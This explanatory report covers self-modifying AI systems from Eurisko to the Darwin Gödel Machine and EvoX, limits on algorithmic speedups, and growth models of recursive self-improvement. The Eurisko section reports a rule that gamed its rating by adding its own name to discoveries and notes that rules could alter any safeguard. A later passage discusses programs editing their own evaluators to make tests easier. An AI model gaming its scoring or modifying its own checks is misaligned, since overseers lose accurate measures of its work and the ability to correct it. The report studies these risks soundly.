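Several programs have improved parts of themselves, and in at least one case this made the search more successful. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that rewrites its own agent program, raised its score on a coding benchmark from 20 to 50 percent, compared with only 39 percent when the original program made all the changes. But the language model and the rules of the search stayed the same throughout, and the experiments don't show later rounds improving faster because of earlier ones.

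### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began work on a self-revising program called Eurisko in 1976. His previous program, AM, had explored mathematics using fixed heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for extreme examples. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that AM made about 200 discoveries before it began to run out of new ones, and that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. Lenat had written the heuristics for working with sets, and they worked badly when AM moved on to number theory.

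Lenat stored Eurisko's rules in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so rules could change other rules. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) gives an example. One rule recommended generalizing anything that had often succeeded, and Eurisko applied it to another rule, replacing "and" with "or" in the first test of whether that rule was relevant. The new version passed the test more often but wasn't useful any more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions.

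Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of ships. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, along with a reasonable starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. After some 10,000 battles and 1,300 hours of computing, it had produced a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons.

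Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organizers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Some of the program's general heuristics still applied, such as choosing values that were nearly but not quite extreme.

Lenat did much of the work. Each morning he went through the night's results, removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 percent, and said neither could have won alone. Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the game. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

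### Why Eurisko stalled

Eurisko could also edit the code that decided what it would work on next, but Lenat reports that this "always resulted in bugs". At first, each of its rules contained large blocks of code, and changing a rule almost always made it useless. Lenat spent years splitting the rules into smaller labeled parts. The average block shrank from 60 lines to three, and changes then worked much more often.

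Five hundred hours of work on mathematics produced only 11 valuable new rules, and none of them was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory.

Another rule quickly reached almost the highest possible rating. Lenat eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the rules could change all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added, he finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it.

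In *Recursion, Magic* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used Eurisko to explain why self-improvement can stop. He argued that each of Eurisko's improvements led to too few further ones. He compared this with a compiler that makes programs 20 percent faster, including itself. The faster compiler has time to find 20 percent more speed-ups, so its next version is 24 percent faster than the original. The version after that is 24.8 percent faster, and the total never exceeds 25 percent.

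Yudkowsky thought Eurisko lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most bad options. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarizes his more general view that a capable process applied to itself should either stall or accelerate rapidly, and is very unlikely to progress at a human-like pace.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation, that programs learn slowly because they know so little. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argue that machine learning and similar methods have trouble scaling up without a large base of knowledge about the world. Lenat then spent decades on Cyc, a project to enter such knowledge by hand. Hanson found the explanation plausible and argued that if knowledge matters more than a program's design, a program is less likely to improve explosively by redesigning itself.

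Language models give Lenat and Hanson some support, because the models' knowledge of code lets them make the kind of edit that usually broke Eurisko. But the models got that knowledge from huge amounts of text, not from facts entered by hand. Knowing which edits make sense is also close to what Yudkowsky meant by insight, so the models' success doesn't settle the dispute.

### Schmidhuber's two proposals

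Genetic programming normally uses fixed rules to alter and combine programs. In a 1987 thesis, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed evolving these rules too, by treating them as programs and judging them by the programs they produce. A further level could then evolve the rules for changing the rules, and so on.

Each added level of search multiplies the number of tests. If one search tests 10,000 programs, comparing 100 sets of rules takes a million tests, and comparing 100 ways of producing those rules takes 100 million.

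In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which uses proof instead of trial to choose changes to its own code. It starts with a formal description of its code, its surroundings and its goal. One part works on the machine's tasks while another searches for proofs. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains, the machine rewrites its code only after proving that the change increases its expected utility, a measure of how well it will achieve its goal. It can rewrite any of its code this way, including the part that searches for proofs.

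A Gödel machine accepts a change to itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, so doing well on a few tests isn't enough. Such proofs are hard to find. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help with one language model and confuse another, and nobody knows how to prove in advance which will happen. The machine could therefore search forever without making a useful change. Its guarantee also depends on the formal description used in the proofs being correct.

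### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Language models made it practical to test changes to a search program instead of proving that they help. In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Optimizer, which starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes another program and a way to score it, prompts a language model for better versions and returns the one that scores highest.

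The improver then works on its own code. The system scores each new improver by running it on several tasks and averaging the scores of the programs it returns. The best new improver replaces the old one and makes the next round of changes.

The improver got better over several rounds when it used GPT-4 as its language model, but it got worse on average with the weaker GPT-3.5. It could change how it used the model but not the model itself, so its success depended on a part it couldn't improve.

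Zhang and colleagues point out that the tasks used for scoring may require different skills from those needed to improve the program that does the improving. They tried to avoid this mismatch by building a coding agent, since improving a coding agent is itself a coding task.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agent programs. At the start, the archive contains one simple agent, which can run commands and can view or replace whole files. Its base model on the main benchmark was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each round then has four steps:

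1. **Choice of parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive, with better odds for agents that have high scores and few working offspring. Every agent keeps some chance.
2. **Self-edit.** The parent examines the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. **Test.** The new agent tries ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries another 50. Agents that solve more than 40 percent of these 60 tasks and rank in the top two then face 140 more.
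4. **Archive.** The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The tasks came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real software projects. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of them, compared with 20 percent for the original. The best verified open-source agent designed by humans at the time performed about as well.

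The improvements were changes to tools and working methods. Agents learned to view selected lines of a file and replace specific text. They also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best one. Part of the gain may come from the additional computing power these extra attempts use.

Some of the gain also came from choosing agents that happened to do well on the selection tasks. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used for selection, but from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, a gain about a third smaller. The 50 percent score on SWE-bench may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

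### What self-modification added

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed or changed. The table shows the best agent's score in each case.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (selection tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
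| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The SWE-bench score rose by 30 points when improved agents could make the changes, and by 19 points when the original agent made every change. Most of the gain therefore required only a language model that could improve an agent program. Self-modification added the other 11 points.

The archive mattered even more. It let the system return to older agents and explore changes that didn't help at first. The line of agents leading to the best one on SWE-bench included two drops in score. Without the archive, one bad edit could spoil everything that followed, and self-modification gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot.

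The differences are probably not just luck. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a 10-point gap is large. But each control has only one reported score, with no measure of spread.

### Transfer to other models

The researchers replaced the base model to see whether the new agent programs depended on it. The first row for each benchmark shows the model the agents ran on during the search.

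| Benchmark | Base model | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the evolved agent was much better with every model, and the gain was larger with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model used in the search. On Polyglot, it gained only about one point with either new model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over to other models, but the Polyglot results only weakly support this.

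Changing the model could help more than changing the agent program. On Polyglot, switching the original agent from o3-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised its score by 21.4 points, compared with 16.5 points from eighty rounds of self-modification.

The agents' improvements carried over to new kinds of task. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, up from the original agent's 14.2 percent. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, with the agent evolved on Polyglot scoring 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, up from the original's 20.0 percent.

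### Agents with promising descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that solves more coding tasks is also better at improving agents. This can be wrong. Suppose one agent scores 45 percent but its descendants average 30, while another scores 35 percent and its descendants average 45. The second is probably better to build on.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor that addresses this. The machine chooses parents by the promise of their whole family line, or clade, so its selection rule is closer to the goal of finding an agent that leads to better agents.

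Other systems differ in when they edit themselves or what they edit. Gödel Agent, which appeared before the Darwin Gödel Machine, modifies its own code while running. Live-SWE-Agent also changes itself during a task, mainly by creating and revising its tools. Hyperagents goes further than the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting the system edit the procedure that makes the modifications. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, this led to gains in several fields.

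### EvoX

Most evolutionary systems have fixed rules for choosing which earlier programs to show the language model and what kind of change to request. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls these rules the search strategy and lets a language model rewrite them during the search.

An inner loop looks for better programs, as in AlphaEvolve. It starts with a simple strategy that picks earlier programs at random. The outer loop works like this:

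1. After a set number of steps, EvoX measures how much the best score has improved.
2. It gives the current strategy a score based on that improvement. A gain counts for more if the best program was already good. For example, the same gain earns a strategy about 1.6 times as much when it starts from a score of 2 as when it starts from 1.
3. If progress is too slow, the system picks a successful earlier strategy and asks a language model to change it. The prompt describes the current programs, including how varied their scores are and how long ago the last big improvement came.
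4. If the new strategy passes a validity check, the inner loop switches to it and keeps all the programs found so far.

The new strategy might use small refinements instead of complete redesigns, or choose parents that are good at different parts of the task. On a signal-processing problem, a fixed strategy made quick progress and then stalled, while switching strategies led to further improvements.

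Liu and colleagues tested EvoX on nearly 200 tasks. With 100 steps each, it beat the other open evolutionary systems on 96 percent of the mathematics and computer-systems tasks. On 172 programming problems, its median score was 75.5, compared with 56.2 for the best competing system. The margins in mathematics were tiny, such as 2.636 against AlphaEvolve's 2.635 on a circle-packing problem.

One of EvoX's larger leads may not be reproducible. On a task that involves placing AI models on chips, EvoX scored 30.52, compared with 26.26 for the best rival. Oved and colleagues ran EvoX 40 times on what appears to be the same task, Prism, and its best score was 26.26. They may have used a different language model than Liu and colleagues did.

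### Do later rounds improve faster?

Suppose a program gains ten points from ten changes. The gains only add up if each change would have helped just as much without the others, but they compound if early changes make later gains larger or easier to find.

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that improvements compound. About 51 percent of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the original agent made every change. Improved agents were therefore better at producing working agents, so over 80 rounds the search had about 41 to build on instead of 26.

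But these are averages over the whole run, so they don't show that the rate of improvement rose. Zhang and colleagues report that gains tapered off quickly when the original agent made every change, while the full system kept improving. Self-modification may only have delayed the slowdown.

A more direct test would be to have agents from rounds 0, 20, 40 and 80 each improve the same original program, using the same base model and the same number of tokens. If self-improvement compounds, the later agents should produce larger gains. The researchers would need to score the results on new tasks, because later agents have had more chances to fit the old ones.

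EvoX has less opportunity to compound its improvements. Its record of strategies is empty at the start of each run, so what it learns about searching on one problem doesn't help with the next. Within a run, new strategies can also stop helping. Oved and colleagues found that EvoX did best on Prism when each run stopped after 60 of the 200 allowed steps.

### Changing the fixed parts

In each of these systems, some important parts stayed outside the program's control.

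| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Its rules of thumb and how it stored them | A small protected part of its code |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver | Base model, scoring tasks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent program | Base model, benchmark, rules for choosing parents and keeping agents |
| EvoX | Rules for choosing programs and requesting changes | Base model, evaluator, scoring of strategies, outer loop |

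Supporters of self-improving systems can reply that these limits were choices made for the experiments. Zhang and colleagues say they kept the model fixed because training one takes a lot of computing power and would have complicated the system. In principle, an agent could also rewrite the program that trains its model. Zhang and colleagues also left changes to the archive's rules for later work, and Hyperagents has since made the modification procedure editable.

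Some systems, such as EvoTune, already change the model's weights. Liu and colleagues list four others. SOAR alternates between searching and training, while ThetaEvolve, TTT-Discover and FLEX use reinforcement learning to improve the model that proposes solutions. These four keep their search strategies fixed, while EvoX changes its strategy but not the model. Changing both would make each round take longer. If every round included a week of training, 80 rounds in a row would take about a year and a half.

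Giving a program control of its own evaluator is harder. A fixed benchmark limits what a program can learn to do, but a program that can edit its benchmark may make the test easier instead of improving. Eurisko's credit-taking rule exploited this kind of weakness. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping one part of a self-improving system unchangeable so it can evaluate the rest and stop it if necessary.

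A protected evaluator can still measure the wrong thing. Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports in *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* that it has seen self-modifications pass benchmarks and then fail in real use. In Schlak (2026), *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, the computer scientist Zitong Yang says that checking results is the main gap on the way to autonomous systems, and that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve.

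Schlak reported in July 2026 that no AI could yet make a complete, improved copy of itself. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, told him there was about a 10 percent chance of a self-improving AI within two years and a 50 percent chance within five. Clune has a financial interest in the answer because he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that has raised more than $650 million to build such an AI.

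## How much faster can algorithms still become?

Some algorithms have almost no room for improvement. Merge sort, for example, sorts a million items with at most 3 percent more comparisons than the proven minimum. In 2026, the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, turned out to have more room for improvement than most experts thought, but the gain at practical sizes is at most a factor of about five. The kernels that run AI models also have more room for improvement. In November 2026, the top-ranked set of kernels on an NVIDIA benchmark was still roughly 2.5 to 4 times slower than the chip's theoretical limit.

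### The fewest comparisons that can sort a list

A sorting program has to tell apart every possible order of its input, because each order needs a different rearrangement. There are n! orders of n different items (for three items, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can tell apart at most 2^k orders. A program therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons, rounded up, in the worst case.

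Sixteen items can be arranged in about 20.9 trillion orders. With 44 comparisons a program can tell apart only 17.6 trillion, so it needs at least 45 to sort them. No search can find a method that needs fewer, however much computing power it uses. In 2023 Florian Stober and Armin Weiß proved that the true minimum is 46, which a method from 1959 achieves.

Sorting a million items by comparing them takes at least about 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort never needs more than 18.95 million. A better method could save at most 2.5 percent of the comparisons. This limit doesn't apply to AlphaDev's speed-ups, which came from running the same kind of steps with fewer or faster instructions.

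A sorting network needs more comparisons because it can't use earlier results to choose the next one. Suppose a program has to insert one more item into a sorted list of 15. Comparing it with the middle item rules out half of the 16 possible places, and three more comparisons find the right one. A network has to include every swap that any input might require. If the new item belongs at the front, shifting all the others along takes 15 swaps, so the network needs 15 comparators. This is why the minimum for a 16-input network is between 57 and 60.

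Radix sort is not bound by the limit because it never compares two items. To sort 32, 11, 31 and 12, it first groups them by last digit to get 11, 31, 32, 12. It then groups them by first digit, keeping the existing order within each group, to get 11, 12, 31, 32. For a million 32-bit integers, a program can read eight bits at a time and place each number in one of 256 groups. Sorting all 32 bits takes four rounds, or four million placements. That is far fewer than 18.49 million comparisons, although each placement may take longer. Long items such as text need more rounds.

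### A limit that experts only believed in

The Fourier transform takes n samples of a signal, such as a sound, and calculates how strongly each of n frequencies is present. Every output depends on every sample, so the direct method takes about n² steps. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, or FFT, which reuses partial sums and takes about n log n steps.

The fastest ways to multiply very long numbers also rely on Fourier transforms. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth.limo, 2026) explains this with 1234 × 5678. Multiplying the digits and adding the products that belong to the same power of ten gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32. Carrying the tens turns these sums into 7,006,652. The school method finds the sums by multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other. A faster program transforms both lists of digits, multiplies the results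 position by position and transforms back to get the same seven sums.

In 2021 the mathematicians David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a method that multiplies n-digit numbers in about n log n steps. According to Harvey's *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), experts widely believed that no method could do better, but nobody had proved it.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI. They included algorithms for the Fourier transform and integer multiplication whose step counts grow slightly more slowly than n log n, as n × (log n)^(1−ε), where ε is a tiny positive number. In the first version of the multiplication algorithm, ε was 2^−182, or about 10^−55. Even if the new algorithm had no other overhead, it would save 1 percent of the steps only when log n itself had more than 10^52 digits.

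The multiplication algorithm arranges the values in a grid with many dimensions and works along all of them at once. Much of the work consists of Walsh transforms, a simpler operation that combines pairs of values along each dimension. The AI found a way to do these slightly faster, but only in huge batches and with many dimensions. Each dimension needs a different prime number as its length, so even ten dimensions require at least 6.5 billion values. Computer scientists call such algorithms galactic because they are faster only at sizes nobody will ever use.

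Harvey nevertheless calls the improvement enormous and the value of ε irrelevant. Earlier records had improved on each other by factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of log n. Once someone has found such a saving, others can also try to enlarge it. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (November 2026) raised ε to about 0.003 for the Fourier transform, with a proof checked in Lean. At a million samples, that would still save less than 1 percent, before counting any overhead.

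### How fast the Fourier transform can be

On November 24, OpenAI went much further and settled the question for linear circuits, the standard theoretical model of the Fourier transform. Maier (2026) describes the model in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. A circuit starts with the samples. Each gate takes two values already available, multiplies each by any constant and adds the results. The number of gates measures how much computation the circuit does.

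With four samples a, b, c and d, calculating each of the four outputs separately takes three gates, or 12 in total. The FFT first calculates a + c, a − c, b + d and b − d, which takes four gates. Each output then needs one more gate, for a total of eight, which is n log₂ n for n = 4.

OpenAI proved that every such circuit needs at least a constant times n√(log n) gates, and that circuits exist whose size grows only very slightly faster than this. Lean checked both proofs. The table leaves out constant factors and shows how much the FFT saved and how much the new circuits could still save.

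| Samples | Direct method to FFT | FFT to the new limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 102 times fewer steps | 3.2 times fewer |
| 1 million | 50,000 times fewer | 4.5 times fewer |
| 1 billion | 33 million times fewer | 5.5 times fewer |

OpenAI's paper doesn't give the constant factor for its circuits, so even these small gains may be unachievable. If the circuits need 100 times as many gates as the formula gives, they beat the FFT only when log n exceeds 10,000, which means n has at least about 3,000 digits.

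Counting gates also leaves out the time spent moving data, which is much of the running time of real programs. The new circuits can also magnify rounding errors, because they must use constants larger than one. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that a circuit without such constants needs on the order of n log n gates. Maier expects medical scanners and audio software to keep using the FFT.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also knew of no direct practical use for the October results. But in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he argues that focusing on this misses how mathematics progresses, and he expects some of the ideas to become useful once people understand them. That prediction is plausible, but it is about the ideas rather than these algorithms.

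As with sorting, a program can avoid the new limit by solving a different problem. For example, if a signal contains only a few strong frequencies, known methods can find them without calculating the rest.

Experts have also overestimated how much algorithms can improve. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent for matrix multiplication could fall to 2, but OpenAI proved in November that it is exactly 9/4.

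### How much algorithms improved in the past

The FFT's huge gain was unusual. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 algorithm families, or groups of algorithms that solve the same problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved enough to change what people could use them for.

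For problems of moderate size, 30 to 43 percent of the algorithm families had improved at least as much as computer hardware. These gains are mostly asymptotic, so faster chips may have helped much more with small problems.

When a family of algorithms stops improving, it may have reached a limit, or people may have run out of ideas. Comparison sorting is already close to the proven minimum number of comparisons. But the FFT's step count hadn't fallen since 1965 until AI systems lowered it twice in two months. A long pause is weak evidence that no better algorithm exists, especially now that AI can search for one.

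### Why a faster part may barely speed up the whole

An algorithm usually does only part of a larger job, and Amdahl's law describes how much faster the whole job gets when that part speeds up. If the part takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the new total time is 1 − p + p/s times the old one.

AlphaEvolve made one of the kernels for training Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19 percent less time. If that saved 1 percent of the total, the kernel must have taken up about 5 percent of training time. The next table shows what further improvements to the same kernel would save.

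| Speed of the kernel, compared with the original | Total training time saved |
|---|---|
| 1.23 times | 1.0% |
| 2 times | 2.7% |
| 10 times | 4.8% |
| Takes no time at all | 5.3% |

The 1 percent is rounded, so the kernel's true share of training time could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 percent. Even a perfect version of this kernel would make little difference to training. Larger savings require speeding up many parts at once. The shares can also change, because designers may build models that use an operation more if it becomes much faster.

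### How close AI kernels are to the hardware's limit

A kernel can't run faster than its chip can do the arithmetic or move the data. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built at NVIDIA and based on this limit, which the team calls the "speed of light" (SOL). The benchmark consists of 235 kernel-writing problems taken from 124 AI models and runs on NVIDIA's B200 chip.

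A program estimates the limit for each problem by dividing the amount of arithmetic by the chip's top calculating speed, and the amount of data by its top memory speed. The longer of the two times is the limit. For one kernel, moving 126 megabytes of data takes at least 0.016 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes at least 0.06, so the limit is 0.06 milliseconds.

Running time relative to the limit is a better measure than speed-up alone, which depends on how slow the original code was. Lin and colleagues found that a kernel could be ten times as fast as the original and still take more than ten times as long as the limit.

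On the benchmark, a kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the hardware limit. The score is (b − h) / ((k − h) + (b − h)), where b is the baseline's time, h is the time at the hardware limit, and k is the kernel's time. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel that takes 70 has closed 60 percent of the gap and scores 50 / (20 + 50), or about 0.71.

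In March 2026, kernels written by NVIDIA's own AI agents had a median score of 0.732 against the original code, which corresponds to closing about 63 percent of the gap. NVIDIA then planned to use these faster kernels as the baseline, so later kernels would have to be faster to get the same score.

By November 11, Amazon's CompoundingKernel ranked first in all three problem collections it had publicly entered. The system uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to write and improve kernels, with more than a thousand agents running at once. The figures come from *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), except for the last column, which divides the perfect kernel's speed-up by Amazon's.

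| Type of problem | Score | Speed-up over baseline | Speed-up of a perfect kernel | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 0.823 | 4.0 times | about 10 times | about 2.5 times |
| Several operations combined | 0.819 | 3.6 times | about 10 times | about 2.8 times |
| Low-precision arithmetic | 0.910 | 9.2 times | about 38 times | about 4 times |

The collection with the highest score also has the most room for improvement. A score of 0.91 means that the kernel has closed about 90 percent of the gap between the baseline and the limit. If the baseline is 38 times slower than the limit, a kernel with that score is still several times slower than the limit.

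The remaining speed-up will probably be harder to find. The first 2 percent of the kernels that Amazon's agents tested produced 81 percent of the total gain in score. The same speed-up adds less to the score as a kernel gets faster, so these figures somewhat exaggerate the slowdown in progress.

Some of the room for improvement may not exist, because a chip may slow down to reduce heat or power use, and the limit assumes that it never does. AI companies also have less to gain than the table suggests. Qu and colleagues expect smaller speed-ups from their kernels in real systems, because those already use well-tuned code.

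However, a program can beat the limit by doing less work. NVIDIA's estimate is based on the size of the data but not its contents, so it misses shortcuts such as skipping repeated values. It also assumes the model's design is fixed. A new chip raises the limit, and new learning methods, such as Primer's, can avoid some of the calculations.

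## Can algorithmic gains compound?

Algorithmic gains already compound to some extent, because better AI helps people find the next improvement. It is unclear whether this feedback could make progress accelerate on a fixed number of chips. Most central estimates of the ratio that decides this lie between 0.8 and 1.9, and the threshold is 1. These estimates may overstate what software can do without more hardware. A rough calculation from September 2026 implies that the current feedback has at most about 60 percent of the strength needed for progress to accelerate.

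### From one gain to the next

Suppose a search makes AI training 1 percent more efficient. The savings lead to a better model, which finds another improvement. Let k be the ratio of each gain to the one before. If k is 0.5, the gains are 1 percent, 0.5 percent, 0.25 percent and so on, approaching a total of 2 percent. For any k below 1, the total approaches the first gain divided by 1 − k. Yudkowsky's self-improving compiler has a k of 0.2, which is why its gains stop at 25 percent.

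| k | Tenth gain | Total after 10 gains | Total after 50 gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.4% | 6.5% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 2.4% | 16% | 1,164% |

(The table simply adds the gains. Multiplying them together would make the larger totals larger still.)

The value of k doesn't determine how long each round takes, which could be a day or a year. The value can also fall if the easy ideas run out, so a process that starts with k above 1 can still stall.

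### The standard growth model

Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to software, it looks like this:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

- **A** is the level of software, such as how much useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- **E** is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
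- **c** is a constant that depends on the units.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because people duplicate each other's work.
- **β** (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort always produces the same percentage gain. If β is 1, the percentage gain halves each time A doubles.

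Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ > β. Researchers usually write this condition as λ/β > 1 and call the ratio r, the returns to research.

For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 1, r is 0.8, and each doubling of A takes about 15 percent longer than the last. If λ stays at 0.8 but β is 0.6, r is 1.33, and each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

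| Doubling of A | Months needed if r = 0.8 | Months needed if r = 1.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 13.8 | 10.4 |
| 5th | 20.9 | 6.9 |
| 10th | 41.8 | 3.4 |

In the second case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. That can't happen, so some limit must stop the process first. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software can still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches such limits.

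The ratio r is closely related to k. Each doubling of the total research done so far produces r doublings of A. If AI does all the research, those r doublings of A supply r doublings of research effort, so r plays the role of k. While people still do much of the work, k is smaller than r.

### Estimates of r

If software has been improving at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E. Both are hard to measure. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers submit changes to a public testing system. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts each gain in playing strength into the extra computing power that would have produced it, and measures effort by the number of tests. It estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1.

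Data for other fields are much thinner. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (*Estimating Idea Production*, 2024) had only an average rate of progress and a count of authors for each of four fields. Their 90 percent interval for linear programming, a common type of optimization problem, runs from 0.25 to 3.10. They warn that dividing the two growth rates probably overstates r substantially for chess.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) is more optimistic about the returns and argues that feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures effort by the number of published papers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate and collects the earlier ones. The confidence level varies among the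 ranges below.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought, first report of 2025 | Several fields | none | 1–4 |
| Forethought, second report of 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

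The choice of data can move r across the threshold. Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, when its staff grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year and its spending on computing power by a factor of about 3.7. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year. If effort means staff alone, r is about 1.3. If computing power makes up two thirds of effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, r falls to about 0.96. Both estimates leave out academic research, which OpenAI also uses. Including it would probably raise r, because it has grown more slowly.

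Tadepalli questions the model because it treats enough weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. That would mean some number of first-year students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which determines how much work AI researchers can do on a given number of chips, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. Progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough, since the tasks that still need people limit progress when only efficiency improves, and the same chips have to cover more tasks when only capability does.

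Tadepalli measured efficiency mainly by how quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a science test has fallen. Combined with three estimates based on training, this gives a gain of about 2.5 times a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4 times a year, so r is just above 1.

Capability seems to be improving much faster than it needs to. Tadepalli based this estimate on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Since 2023, the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long they take a person, has doubled about every 131 days. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people.

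Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. The simulations only sample from a range of published inputs, so this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. They give stronger support to the finding that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since it was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 percent of simulations.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the feedback while people are still involved. Their estimate, k, is the product of three numbers: how much a better algorithm improves a model, how much a better model improves research, and how much extra research improves algorithms.

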